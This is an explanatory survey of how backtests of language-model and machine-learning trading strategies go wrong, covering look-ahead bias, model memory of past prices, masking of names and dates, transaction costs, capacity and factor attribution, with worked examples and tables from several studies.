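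Comparing each trade with the average of the same list removes part of the bias. Wang measured returns after 11 kinds of news, good and bad, over four holding periods, for 88 combinations. Fourteen combinations had a t-statistic of at least 2 in absolute value when returns were compared with the S&P 500 fund, but only four did when returns were compared with the average of the 56 stocks, about as many as chance would produce.

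### Scaling with the whole record

Researchers often standardize a model's inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculate the average and standard deviation over the whole record, including the test period, the rescaled values contain information about later prices. A share that starts at 100 and ends at 200 spends its first year far below its full-record average, and a model can learn that such a share tends to rise.

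This leak can create a profit even on a random walk, where no rule that uses only past prices has an expected profit. Suppose a trader holds more of the asset the further its price is below average, and sells it short when the price is above average. This rule has zero expected profit if the average comes from past prices, but it makes money if the average comes from the full record. An upward step tomorrow raises all later prices and therefore the full-record average, so today's position already reflects part of that step. On a random walk of 1,000 days, the rule's annual Sharpe ratio averages about 0.8. Calculating the average and standard deviation from the training data alone, or afresh each day from the data up to that point, removes the leak.

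### Randomly chosen validation days

Model builders compare models on validation data held back from training. If they pick the validation days at random, the training data will contain the days just before and after most of them. This leaks information about the validation outcomes when the target covers several days. The 20-day returns starting on Monday and Tuesday share 19 of their 20 days, so they are almost equal. Inputs such as past returns also change little from one day to the next. A flexible model can therefore predict a validation day's outcome nearly correctly by copying the outcome of a neighboring training day, which it could not do with new data.

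Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, measured the effect of look-ahead bias at Everesteer, a Budapest company that runs a platform on which AI agents build forecasting models. They gave the agents several decades of futures data without instrument names or dates. The agents had to forecast how the instruments would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. Each agent wrote its own training code and reported a validation score. The researchers then scored its forecasts on four later years whose outcomes it had never received. Both scores were rank correlations between forecasts and outcomes, so they measured accuracy, not profit.

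The experiment used four of Anthropic's Claude models and ten prompts, with five runs for each combination. Of the 162 usable runs that included a validation score, 28 validated on randomly chosen days. In 26 of those 28, the reported score was more than 0.2 above the score on the later years. Typical scores on the later years were around 0.11, so the agents overstated their results roughly threefold or more. In the 115 runs that validated on a separate block of time, the reported score was close to the score on the later years, with a median difference of −0.009.

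How often agents made the mistake depended partly on the model. Across seven of the ten prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked random days in 18 of 35 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 never did. Several agents noticed the leak and switched to a safer split. When one prompt required validation on blocks of days separated from the training data by a gap, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. The gap must be at least as long as the target period, so that no training outcome overlaps a validation day.

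Validation on a later period can still mislead if the period is short and unusual. The platform also offered a practice year, in which 96% of the usable models had negative scores, although 98% had positive scores in all four later years. In a second experiment, where agents staked virtual money, eight agents reversed their forecasts to fit the practice year, and the reversed forecasts lost money on 24 of 25 stakes.

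### News joined by date instead of by minute

American companies often publish their results after the stock market closes at 16:00 New York time. If a database stores only the date of each headline, it pairs a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price, so a backtest that trades at the close reacts to news published five minutes later.

Wang's benchmark shows how much this is worth. A simple rule buys a stock for one day after a headline about better results or a raised outlook, and sells it short after worse results or a lowered one. Wang ran it on headlines from 2026 in two ways, with these average returns per trade in basis points:

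| How the backtest uses headlines | All trades | Headlines published after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by date, traded from close to close | +32.0 | +103.0 |
| Replayed by publication minute, traded from the next open | −6.7 | −8.3 |

The 178 headlines from after the close account for the difference. By the next morning, the price had already moved.

The false profit appears only when a model both sees the headline early and trades at the earlier price. Wang also let two language models see each evening's headlines before they decided, but carried out their orders at the next day's opening price. Their total returns changed by −1.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9, so seeing the news early had no clear benefit.

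Wang's benchmark includes a test for leaks of future data. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and reruns the backtest using the model's recorded answers. If anything the model received up to that day changes, future data has leaked. To check the test, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, including headlines joined by date and a four-hour time-zone error. The models traded only every fifth day, but the original test often chose days in between, and it caught 36 of the 48 leaks. When it used the days on which the models made decisions, it caught all 48.

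### What a language model remembers

This test cannot find leaks inside the model. A language model is trained on text written up to a cutoff date, and if the test period is before that date, some of the text probably describes what happened to the shares. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could give closing levels of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates before its cutoff, but made very large errors for later dates.

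Putting a date in the prompt, such as "Today is 1 March 2020", does not remove look-ahead bias because it changes the model's input but not its weights. Articles from 2023 about Nvidia's rise will have made the model more likely to make favorable statements about Nvidia in general, and the weights do not record which article each association came from. The date may stop the model from mentioning later events, but it does not remove their influence on the choice between buying and selling.

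Wang's earnings study measured this memory directly. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates around an earnings announcement, and asked whether the stock would beat the S&P 500. The model was right for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Trading on its answers earned 18.5 basis points per announcement before the cutoff, but the model abstained from every trade after it. Over all 598 announcements it was right 57.9% of the time, while no model that received headlines, prices and other data got above 54.5%.

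Memory can also raise a trading agent's profit. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash could trade before each of the same announcements, once with the stock's name and once without. Before its cutoff, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with names and 1.4 without. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 with names. Names made a difference of at most 7 basis points for the three other models that Wang tested on all 598 announcements. In Wang's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual stocks had moved in 2022, but names did not improve its forecasts from price data. A model may therefore remember a period without using that memory when it trades, so a backtest has to check both whether the model remembers the period and whether it trades on that memory.

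### Testing after the training cutoff, or training up to a date

The most direct remedy is to test a model only on events after its training cutoff. Benhenda used the drop in performance across the cutoff as a measure of look-ahead bias. Language-model agents traded five large technology stocks with monthly rebalancing, first from April to September 2021 and then from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five stocks returned about 25% in each period. The table shows how far some of the strategies were above or below that, in percentage points:

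| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The Llama and DeepSeek models lost their advantage in 2024, as they would if they had relied on memory of 2021. But the random strategy, which has no memory, also fell, by 10.3 points, so the two periods differed in ways unrelated to training data. Two six-month periods and five similar stocks are too few to separate these differences from the effect of memory. DeepSeek's cutoff, July 2024, also lies within the second period.

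Testing after the cutoff often leaves little data. In Wang's earnings study, only 75 of the 598 announcements came after every model's cutoff. With 75 announcements, a model must get the direction right more than 62.7% of the time for a statistically significant result, compared with 54.2% for all 598. The test period also restarts with each new model, so researchers cannot compare an old and a new model over a long common record.

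Developers can instead train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model of this kind from PiT-Inference, has a stated cutoff of January 2020. Its results in Benhenda's test were stable, as were those of two smaller models from the same company. A genuine cutoff would produce stable results, since both test periods came after 2020, but stability over two half-years is weak evidence that the cutoff holds. The approach is also expensive, because a backtest from 2005 to 2020 with a fresh model each year would require training 16 models. The early models would also have much less text to learn from.

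### "From Knowing to Doing": hiding names and dates

A third remedy is to keep the model and hide what would trigger its memory. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a benchmark around this idea. Language models trade the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, using only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The benchmark has no news or company accounts, so anything a model says about a company's business must come from its training. It can hide identities at four levels:

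| Level | Companies | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real stock codes | Real dates |
| Stock-blind | Aliases such as asset_0006 | Real dates |
| Date-blind | Real stock codes | Day numbers |
| Blinded | Aliases | Day numbers |

The aliases stay the same during a run and change between runs. When a model uses a tool to look up a share, the software translates the alias into the real code, fetches the data and puts the alias back before the model sees the result.

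In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one model recommended buying more of SH601857, the stock code of the oil company PetroChina, as a "defensive blue-chip". When it received the same numbers under aliases, it declined to trade in all 25 cases, so the recommendation came from the stock code and not from the data.

The models' stated reasons changed in the same way. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash called the distiller Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" when it saw real codes, but wrote only about returns, volatility and rankings under full masking. The models still mentioned a company's industry when only the dates were hidden, but mostly stopped when only the codes were hidden, so the codes triggered most of the memory.

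The effect on returns was much smaller. Step-3.5-Flash traded in ten periods of about two months each. When it received only the list of companies and its account balance, its median return was −0.16% with real names, and it held cash throughout under full masking. When it could look up market data, it did trade under full masking, and its median return was −1.83%, compared with −2.11% with names. For GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7, names raised the median return by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. The model that declined 25 times out of 25 therefore shows how large the effect of a name can be, but it is not typical of how masked models trade.

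Masking works only if a model cannot work out the identities from the numbers. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had ten language models attack the masked data. Each attacker received 200 samples and tried to guess the stock and the date:

| Guess | Best attacker | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Stock, among five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date, within seven trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
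| Stock among five guesses and date within seven days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the masking effectively cuts off the models' memory. The attackers rarely identified both the stock and the date, but the best ones identified each separately at least seven times as often as random guessing would. The date alone could help a trading model, which may recognize the autumn of 2024 and recall that Chinese shares jumped. Each attack also used a single sample, whereas a trading model sees the same aliases day after day and might gather more clues.

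The main comparison covered ten models from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, with full masking and free use of the research tools:

| Model | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 1.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 0.98 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 0.98 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | 0.89 |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | not reported |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | 0.49 |
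| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 0.19 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | 0.10 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −0.34 |

Five of the ten beat the index, as did 14 of 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on data up to 2022. After Zhu and colleagues separated out returns from the market and from investment styles, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a non-negative contribution from stock selection (+0.2%). They ran this long comparison only with masking, so it does not show how much the models would have gained from seeing names over the same period.

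### What masking also removes

An analyst in January 2024 knew that PetroChina sells oil and Kweichow Moutai sells expensive liquor, and could use this to judge what a fall in the oil price meant for each company. A model can legitimately use the same knowledge in a backtest. Masking company names prevents the model from using it, along with any memory of later prices. Hiding dates also removes ordinary knowledge of the calendar, such as when companies report their results. A masked test therefore measures a model under a handicap it would not have in real trading.

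One way to separate memory from legitimate knowledge is to run the model with and without names, both before and after its training cutoff. The difference between the two runs reflects both memory and knowledge before the cutoff, but only knowledge after it. Wang's earnings study found that, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, names added 30.3 basis points per announcement before the cutoff and subtracted 22.0 after it, which suggests that the earlier gain came from memory.

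The pattern was different when the same study had models choose which stocks to buy after bad news. Stocks chosen with names did better in six of eight comparisons. When models reasoned in four steps, this advantage did not shrink consistently after the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 2.43 percentage points over 20 days after the cutoff, with an interval from 0.22 to 5.52. Knowing what kind of company had fallen may have helped. But names hurt Llama 3.2 3B by 4.17 points after its cutoff, and each model ran only once, so the evidence that such knowledge helped is weak.

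### Measuring the memory and subtracting it

Statistical tests can estimate how much a model's forecasts rely on memory. One test, which Benhenda summarises, uses the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a prompt. Unusually high probabilities suggest that the model saw similar text in training. If the model's forecasts are more accurate for prompts with such probabilities, memory has probably helped. The test requires access to the word probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Benhenda also points out that it applies to individual forecasts and not to a complete trading system. It can show that a backtest is unreliable, but it does not produce a corrected profit.

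Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to correct the answers themselves with a method called FinCAD. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. FinCAD runs the model twice for each word. The first run uses the normal prompt with the market data, and the second uses a prompt that omits the data and asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines the two scores:

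$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{memory}}.$$

Suppose "buy" scores 1 point higher than "sell" with the data, and 2 points higher from memory. With no correction, the model would choose "buy" over "sell" with 73% probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap falls to $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$, and the probability falls to 62%.

Li and colleagues searched for the memory prompt automatically, by testing which wording best helped a model recall whether stocks had risen or fallen between 2005 and 2015. They set $\alpha$ separately for each company and date, making it higher when the model is more confident about that date than it usually is about the company, and when its confidence varies a lot between dates. Steady confidence may only reflect a general view of the company, which the method is meant to preserve.

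They tested FinCAD on five small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models traded the stocks of five large technology and internet companies from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD lowered Qwen2.5-14B's final account value by 45% on average. In 2025, after the cutoff, it changed that model's account values by less than 2% on average and did not change Phi-4-14B's. A successful correction should produce this pattern. Even without FinCAD, however, Qwen2.5-14B earned less than buying and holding on each of the five stocks. The lower returns show that FinCAD changed the model's trades, but not that the lost returns came from memory.

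A second experiment asked whether a backtest on old data ranks models in the same order as a test after the cutoff. Li and colleagues ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios from trading an S&P 500 fund in 2010 to 2020 and again in 2025, and calculated the average rank correlation between the two orders:

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 backtest | Correlation with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
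| Names replaced by aliases | 0.55 |
| Stricter instruction not to use later knowledge | 0.48 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |

Aliases and stricter instructions made the old backtest a worse guide to 2025. The gain from FinCAD is small and disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The 2025 ranking also comes from one year and one run per model. On general tests of reasoning and coding, FinCAD's effect on average accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 4.3 points for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is only partial. It also needs the model's internal scores, so researchers cannot apply it to most commercial models.

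### Archived news and live markets

Replaying archived news in order of publication deals with leaks in the data. Wang's benchmark shows a model each headline only after the minute it was published. If the archive gives a date but no time, the benchmark treats the headline as published at the end of that day, so errors make the news late rather than early. Anyone can rerun the test with a new model. The replay doesn't stop a model from remembering events from its training data, so Wang also runs each period with and without names and reports results from after the training cutoff separately. The results also depend on the accuracy of the archive's timestamps.

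Live trading rules out both kinds of leak because the outcome does not exist yet when the model decides. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a platform on which models including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek trade currencies in live markets under identical conditions. However, researchers cannot repeat a live test on the same days to see how much a model's results vary or to compare a newer model with earlier ones.

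## Transaction costs, execution and market impact

A backtest without look-ahead bias can still show a profit that no trader could have earned, because real trades cost money and move prices. Each trade has a cost, so trading costs reduce profits most when forecasts change often.

### Turnover and the break-even cost

Turnover is the value traded in a period as a share of the capital invested. A trader who sells a tenth of a portfolio and puts the money into other shares has a turnover of 20%, since the sale and the purchase both count. (Some studies count this as 10%, so the cost figure has to follow the same convention.) For costs that are proportional to the amount traded,

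$$\text{net return} = \text{gross return} - \text{turnover} \times \text{cost per unit traded}.$$

Suppose a trading rule earns 4 basis points a day before costs, has a turnover of 100% a day and pays 5 basis points on the value traded. It loses 1 basis point a day after costs. Over 252 trading days, without compounding, costs turn a gain of about 10% into a loss of about 2.5%.

The break-even cost is the cost per unit traded at which the net return is zero. It equals the gross return divided by the turnover, which here gives 4 basis points. With a turnover of 10% a day, the same gross return would give a break-even cost of 40 basis points. Readers can compare the break-even cost with their own trading costs. At 4 basis points, a trading firm that pays 2 would make money from the rule, but a private investor who pays 10 would not. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang,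 2026) recommends that every paper on trading with language models report the break-even cost.

A rule that competes with buying and holding has a lower break-even cost, because its advantage can disappear long before its profit does. Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, illustrate this with ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. Their rules calculate signals after each day's close and hold the resulting positions over the next day. One rule combines the kinds of inputs that a language-model agent would use, although no language model took part. The total returns depended heavily on the assumed cost:

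| Strategy | No costs | 10 basis points | 25 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 120% | 120% | 120% |
| Moving average | 124% | 110% | 90% |
| Rule imitating a language-model agent | 147% | 131% | 108% |
| The same rule without company events | 135% | 116% | 90% |

All three active rules beat buying and holding when trading is free, but none does when trading costs 25 basis points. Interpolation between the columns suggests that the imitation agent loses its advantage at about 17 basis points and the moving average at about 3.

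The same paper audits 30 studies of language models in trading. Yao and Zheng found that 14 of them addressed costs or turnover at least partially, though Zhang reports that a later version of the paper withholds such counts until the authors have validated them.

### What a trade costs

Commission is the broker's fee. A fixed fee of one dollar is 10 basis points of a $1,000 trade and 0.1 basis points of a $100,000 trade. Many backtests deduct only commission. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that this omits the spread, price impact, financing, failed orders and delays.

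The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering (the bid) and the lowest price a seller is offering (the ask). If the bid is 99.98 and the ask 100.02, a trader who buys or sells immediately loses about 2 basis points relative to the midpoint on each trade.

Researchers who have only daily closing prices can estimate the spread from the way prices bounce. Some closing trades happen at the bid and others at the ask, so a rise caused by the bounce tends to precede a fall. In a model that the economist Richard Roll published in 1984, the cost $c$ of one trade is

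$$c = \sqrt{-\text{Cov}(\Delta P_t, \Delta P_{t+1})},$$

where $\Delta P_t$ is the price change on day $t$.

Spreads vary widely between companies. According to *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019), the most common spread on US stocks in 2014 was 5 basis points. Published strategies that put equal amounts into every stock typically paid 67 basis points, because they hold many small companies, whose spreads are wider.

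Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. Suppose that sellers offer 100 shares at $50.00, 300 at $50.05 and 600 at $50.10. Someone who buys 100 shares pays $50.00 a share, while someone who buys all 1,000 pays an average of $50.075, or 15 basis points more. Large investors therefore split their orders over hours or days, which reduces the impact, but the price may move against them while they wait.

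Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, estimated price impact by regressing each US stock's daily return on that day's buyer-initiated minus seller-initiated trades. On average, net purchases of 0.1% of a company's shares went with a price rise of about 0.65%. Estimates vary widely, and one earlier study they cite gives a range from less than half that figure to nearly five times it. A trade of a given value moves the price roughly half as much in a company twice the size.

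A short seller pays a fee to borrow the shares. The fee depends on how long the position lasts, not on turnover, so a fee of 3% a year costs 25 basis points a month even if the trader never changes the position. Interest on borrowed money works the same way.

Taxes can fall on trades or on profits. Britain charges 0.5% on most share purchases, which alone would wipe out the profit of the rule that earns 4 basis points a day. A tax on profits is less likely to make a strategy unprofitable, but it matters when comparing the strategy with an index fund, whose owner can put off the tax for years.

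Trading with an AI system also incurs computing costs. These depend on how often the model runs and hardly at all on the amount invested, so they reduce percentage returns most in small accounts.

### Filling simulated orders

The simplest backtests assume that every order fills in full at the quoted price without moving it. Many trade at the same closing price they used to compute the signal, which is a form of look-ahead bias.

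A backtest uses recorded prices, which do not include the impact of the simulated orders. A real buy order would have used up the cheapest offers, so later trades would have happened at different prices, and other traders might have noticed and reacted. Researchers therefore have to estimate the impact with a model based on other orders, and the model becomes less reliable as the simulated order grows beyond the sizes in the data.

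Many backtests assume that a limit order to buy is filled whenever the recorded price falls to the limit. In a real market, other orders at that price may be ahead in the queue, and the order is most likely to be filled when sellers are pushing the price lower. If the price touches the limit and then rises, the backtest includes a favorable purchase that a real trader would often have missed.

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested how much the rules for filling orders affect a comparison. Twelve trading policies, five of them using signals from language models, traded the same simulated price paths under six sets of rules. The most generous filled every order immediately and in full. The default rules delayed each order by one period, limited it to 5% of the volume traded in the period and set the price at

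$$p_{\text{close}}\left(1 \pm \left[\frac{\text{spread}}{2} + 0.0002 + 0.15\,\frac{q}{V} + 0.1\,v\right]\right),$$

with a plus for purchases and a minus for sales. Here $q$ is the number of shares in the order, $V$ the volume in the period and $v$ the period's price range as a share of the closing price. The term with $q/V$ is the price impact. An order for 5% of the volume pays 75 basis points in impact, and an order for 350 shares out of a million pays half a basis point.

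Xue ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio under the generous and the default rules. The rank correlation was 0.82 in calm markets but only 0.21 in volatile ones. In volatile markets, the top five policies under the generous rules were all conventional, while four of the top five under the default rules used language models. The accounts were too small for price impact to matter, so delays, unfilled orders and other costs explain the change in ranking.

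Chance also affected the two correlations, because the simulations had only two assets and 12 decisions per run. The correlations' 95% intervals, 0.48 to 0.94 and 0.00 to 0.52, overlap. With ten assets and a slightly smaller set of policies, the correlation in volatile markets was 0.85. The way the researcher fills orders therefore affects rankings most in short tests with few assets.

### Published strategies after costs

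Novy-Marx and Velikov calculated what 23 well-known stock strategies would have earned after spreads. Each strategy ranks US stocks on some characteristic, buys the best tenth and sells the worst tenth short, with more money in larger companies. The data start in 1963 or 1973 and run to 2012. These are five of the strategies, with all figures in percent. All but the last column are monthly:

| Strategy | Gross return | Turnover of each side | Trading cost | Net return | Break-even cost per replacement |
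|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 8.1 |
| Momentum | 1.33 | 34.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| Short-run reversals | 0.37 | 90.9 | 1.65 | −1.28 | 0.20 |
| Industry-relative reversals | 0.98 | 90.3 | 1.78 | −0.80 | 0.54 |
| Reversals combined with industry momentum | 1.61 | 91.0 | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

The value strategy buys stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value, and momentum buys the past year's winners. Short-run reversals buys the past month's losers, and its industry-relative version buys stocks that lagged their own industry. Turnover is the share of the long or short side that the trader replaces each month. The last column is the gross return divided by twice the turnover, which is the cost of selling one holding and buying another at which the strategy breaks even.

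All five strategies paid about 0.8% to 1.0% for each replacement. The winners differed from the losers in how often they traded and how much they earned per trade. The industry-relative strategy had twice the gross return of the value strategy, yet it lost 0.80% a month, while the value strategy kept nearly all of its gross return.

These costs leave out price impact, borrowing fees and taxes. They also include the spread on every trade, although large investment firms employ departments to pay less than that.

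The net returns come mostly from data that researchers used to discover the strategies. *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* measures returns after publication. The 90th-percentile strategy still earned about 56 basis points a month before costs. After trading costs, and counting only the years after 2005, this fell to 6 basis points, even though the strategies used cost-reducing techniques.

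Trading costs are a particular problem for machine-learning forecasts, which change often and can favor small companies. In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2021) studied strategies based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Profits shrank considerably when they excluded very small companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further, because the strategies had high turnover and took extreme positions. But the signals still identified mispriced stocks, and they remained profitable in recent years and for purchases, which need no borrowed shares.

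There is less evidence on language-model traders. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system in which several language-model agents play different roles at a trading firm. On five stocks over one year, the system's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. They add that the published results are not detailed enough to reconstruct either ratio.

### Capacity

Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can manage before price impact uses up its profit. Novy-Marx and Velikov assess capacity from the position of the last trader to arrive, who buys after others have pushed the price up and sells after others have pushed it down.

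Their rough calculation for momentum shows how capacity depends on turnover. Suppose that new traders put $D$ dollars into stocks with a total market value of $M$. They buy a fraction $D/M$ of each company, and with an elasticity of $\varepsilon$ this raises prices by $\varepsilon D/M$. The last trader loses that much on every replacement, so with a monthly turnover of $T$, adding the long and short sides together, the monthly loss is $T\varepsilon D/M$. Setting it equal to the strategy's return after spreads, $s$, gives

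$$D = \frac{s\,M}{\varepsilon\,T}.$$

Each side of the momentum strategy holds about 5% of a $20 trillion market, so $M$ is $1 trillion. With $s = 0.68\%$, $\varepsilon = 6.53$ and $T = 0.69$, the capacity is about $1.5 billion on each side.

More detailed estimates, based on actual positions and on versions of the strategies that divide the money among more stocks, give about $5 billion for momentum, $50 billion for value and about half a billion for the few fast strategies that remain profitable after the bid-ask spread. A researcher who reports a fast strategy's return on a $10,000 account may therefore be right about the return, even though the strategy can earn little money in total.

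### Paying for the model

Ramdowar (2026), in *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?*, charged a portfolio for the AI research behind it. Ramdowar's company runs iPulse AI, a platform where language-model agents write reports and forecast stock prices. The company budgets $3,000, including retries and infrastructure, for a full run covering 500 assets. For the 203 stocks in the test, the model's input and output would have cost about $500 at standard prices.

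One simulated portfolio paid for a new run and bought the ten stocks with the highest forecast returns. The other ranked the stocks by forecasts from the previous run, adjusted for current prices, and paid nothing for research. Both paid 10 basis points on each trade. These were their returns from early May to the end of July 2026:

| Starting capital | New forecasts | Old forecasts |
|---|---|---|
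| $10,000 | −26.1% | +2.4% |
| $100,000 | +2.4% | +2.4% |
| $300,000 | +4.6% | +2.4% |
| $1,000,000 | +5.3% | +2.4% |

The capital at which the research pays for itself follows from setting the final values equal. If the research costs $R$, and one dollar grows to $W_{\text{new}}$ or $W_{\text{old}}$ before that cost, then $(C-R)W_{\text{new}} = C\,W_{\text{old}}$, so

$$C = \frac{R}{1 - W_{\text{old}}/W_{\text{new}}}.$$

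This gives about $100,000 for the period in the table and $108,000 for July to September. Running the system every week would cost $156,000 a year, or 52% of a $300,000 account.

The gain from new forecasts is uncertain. In those two periods, the portfolios based on new forecasts returned 4.2% on average at $300,000, against 1.7% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Without the best stock in each, the average was 1.2%. Judged by forecast error, the new research did not look worth buying. Its MAE for three-month returns was 13.51 percentage points, against 13.55 for the old growth forecasts restarted from the current price. Yet when Ramdowar ranked the stocks by these three-month forecasts, the two top-ten lists shared only one to four stocks.

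The cost of running the model sets a minimum profitable size for a strategy, and price impact sets a maximum. For example, a hypothetical strategy might earn 2% in a quarter before these costs, pay $3,000 for research and lose 1% of its capital to price impact for every million dollars invested. It would make money only with between about $163,000 and $1.84 million invested, and its profit would be highest, at $7,000, with $1 million.

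### Building costs into the rule and the forecast

Traders can reduce costs by trading less often on the same forecast. Novy-Marx and Velikov found that the most effective simple method was to set a stricter rule for buying a stock than for keeping it. A trader buys a stock when it enters the top 10% of the ranking but sells only when it drops out of the top 20%. For momentum, this cut the turnover of each side from 34.5% to 18.8% a month. The gross return fell from 1.33% to 1.20%, but the net return rose from 0.68% to 0.85%. Keeping stocks until they left the top half reduced the loss on industry-relative reversals from 0.80% to 0.31% a month.

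The choice of rule can change which forecast wins. Compare the forecast from the earlier example with a slower one, at a cost of 5 basis points:

| Forecast and rule | Gross return per day | Turnover per day | Net return per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, trading on every change | 4 | 100% | −1 |
| Slow, trading on every change | 2 | 10% | +1.5 |
| Fast, trading only on large changes | 3 | 20% | +2 |

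Without costs, the fast forecast is twice as profitable as the slow one. If traders act on every change in the forecast, the slow one becomes more profitable once costs exceed about 2.2 basis points. If they ignore small changes, the fast forecast is more profitable again.

Trading costs can also be included in a model's training. A model trained to predict next month's return learns to rely on signals that are strong and brief. Suppose one signal predicts a gain of 0.3% next month and nothing afterwards, while another predicts 0.1% a month for a year. The brief signal has about nine times the R² for one-month returns, but if buying and selling the stock costs 0.5%, trading on it loses 0.2%. The lasting signal earns 0.7% over the year after the same cost.

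Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) argue that machine-learning portfolios perform poorly after costs because models that ignore costs rely too much on short-lived signals in small stocks. Their model learns the size of each position directly, with trading costs in its objective, and achieves higher net returns for a given level of risk.

Overconfident forecasts also raise costs by leading traders to take large positions that they soon have to reverse. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, corrected forecast distributions for stock-index futures, giving most weight to the errors that cost a trader most. With the correction, positions hit their limits 5.1% of the time instead of 16.0%, and the Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29. Both versions lost money, so the test supports the correction method but not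 the strategy.

### Informative forecasts that lose money

A forecast can be informative even if trading on it loses money after costs. The rule that earns 4 basis points a day before costs may reflect real knowledge of the next day's price. Costs even help such predictability to last, because nobody can profit from trading on it while the predicted move is smaller than the cost of a trade. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore regard only patterns that are profitable after costs as strong evidence against efficient markets. Patterns that are unprofitable after costs support the weaker claim that some investors trade at bad times. Whether a rule is profitable after costs can also depend on the period tested, since US trading costs fell sharply after 2000.

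A forecast that is too weak to trade on by itself can still help someone who has to trade anyway. Suppose a pension fund must buy $10 million of shares this week, and the forecast predicts an average fall of 4 basis points tomorrow. Waiting a day saves $4,000 on average, though the price may rise instead, and the fund pays the spread once in either case. Novy-Marx and Velikov describe a similar method for investors who already follow a slow strategy. These investors use a fast signal only to postpone trades that look badly timed, so they gain from the signal while trading less.

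## Profit that does not come from forecasting

A strategy can earn money after realistic costs even if its forecasts have no predictive value. If the forecasts are usually positive, a rule that buys whenever the forecast is positive will be in the market most of the time and earn most of the market's return. Borrowing to buy more shares raises that return in good years, and a strategy that favors small companies or recent winners earns whatever such shares earn. A model can also take the same kind of position regardless of its training data, and make money if those positions suit the period.

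A regression on the returns of the market and of common investment styles can measure the first few of these effects. It cannot show whether a model learned a pattern from its data or would have produced the same pattern regardless of the data. That question is central to a dispute about a model that used 12,000 predictors and 12 months of data to time the US stock market.

### Separating exposure from alpha

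Researchers represent each style by a factor, the return of a simple portfolio that buys one group of shares and sells another short. The size factor buys small companies and sells large ones, while the value and momentum factors work like the strategies of those names in the previous section. With $F_{k,t}$ for the return of factor $k$, the regression that estimates alpha becomes

$$r_t - r_f = \alpha + \beta_m (m_t - r_f) + \sum_k \beta_k F_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

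Each $\beta$ measures how strongly the strategy moves with one factor when the others stay the same. Over the whole record $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero, so the average excess return splits exactly into alpha and the contributions of the factors. An invented strategy that earned 14% a year above the risk-free rate might split like this:

| Source | Average return of the factor (%) | Exposure | Contribution (%) |
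|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 8 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Momentum | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Size | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alpha | | | 1.0 |

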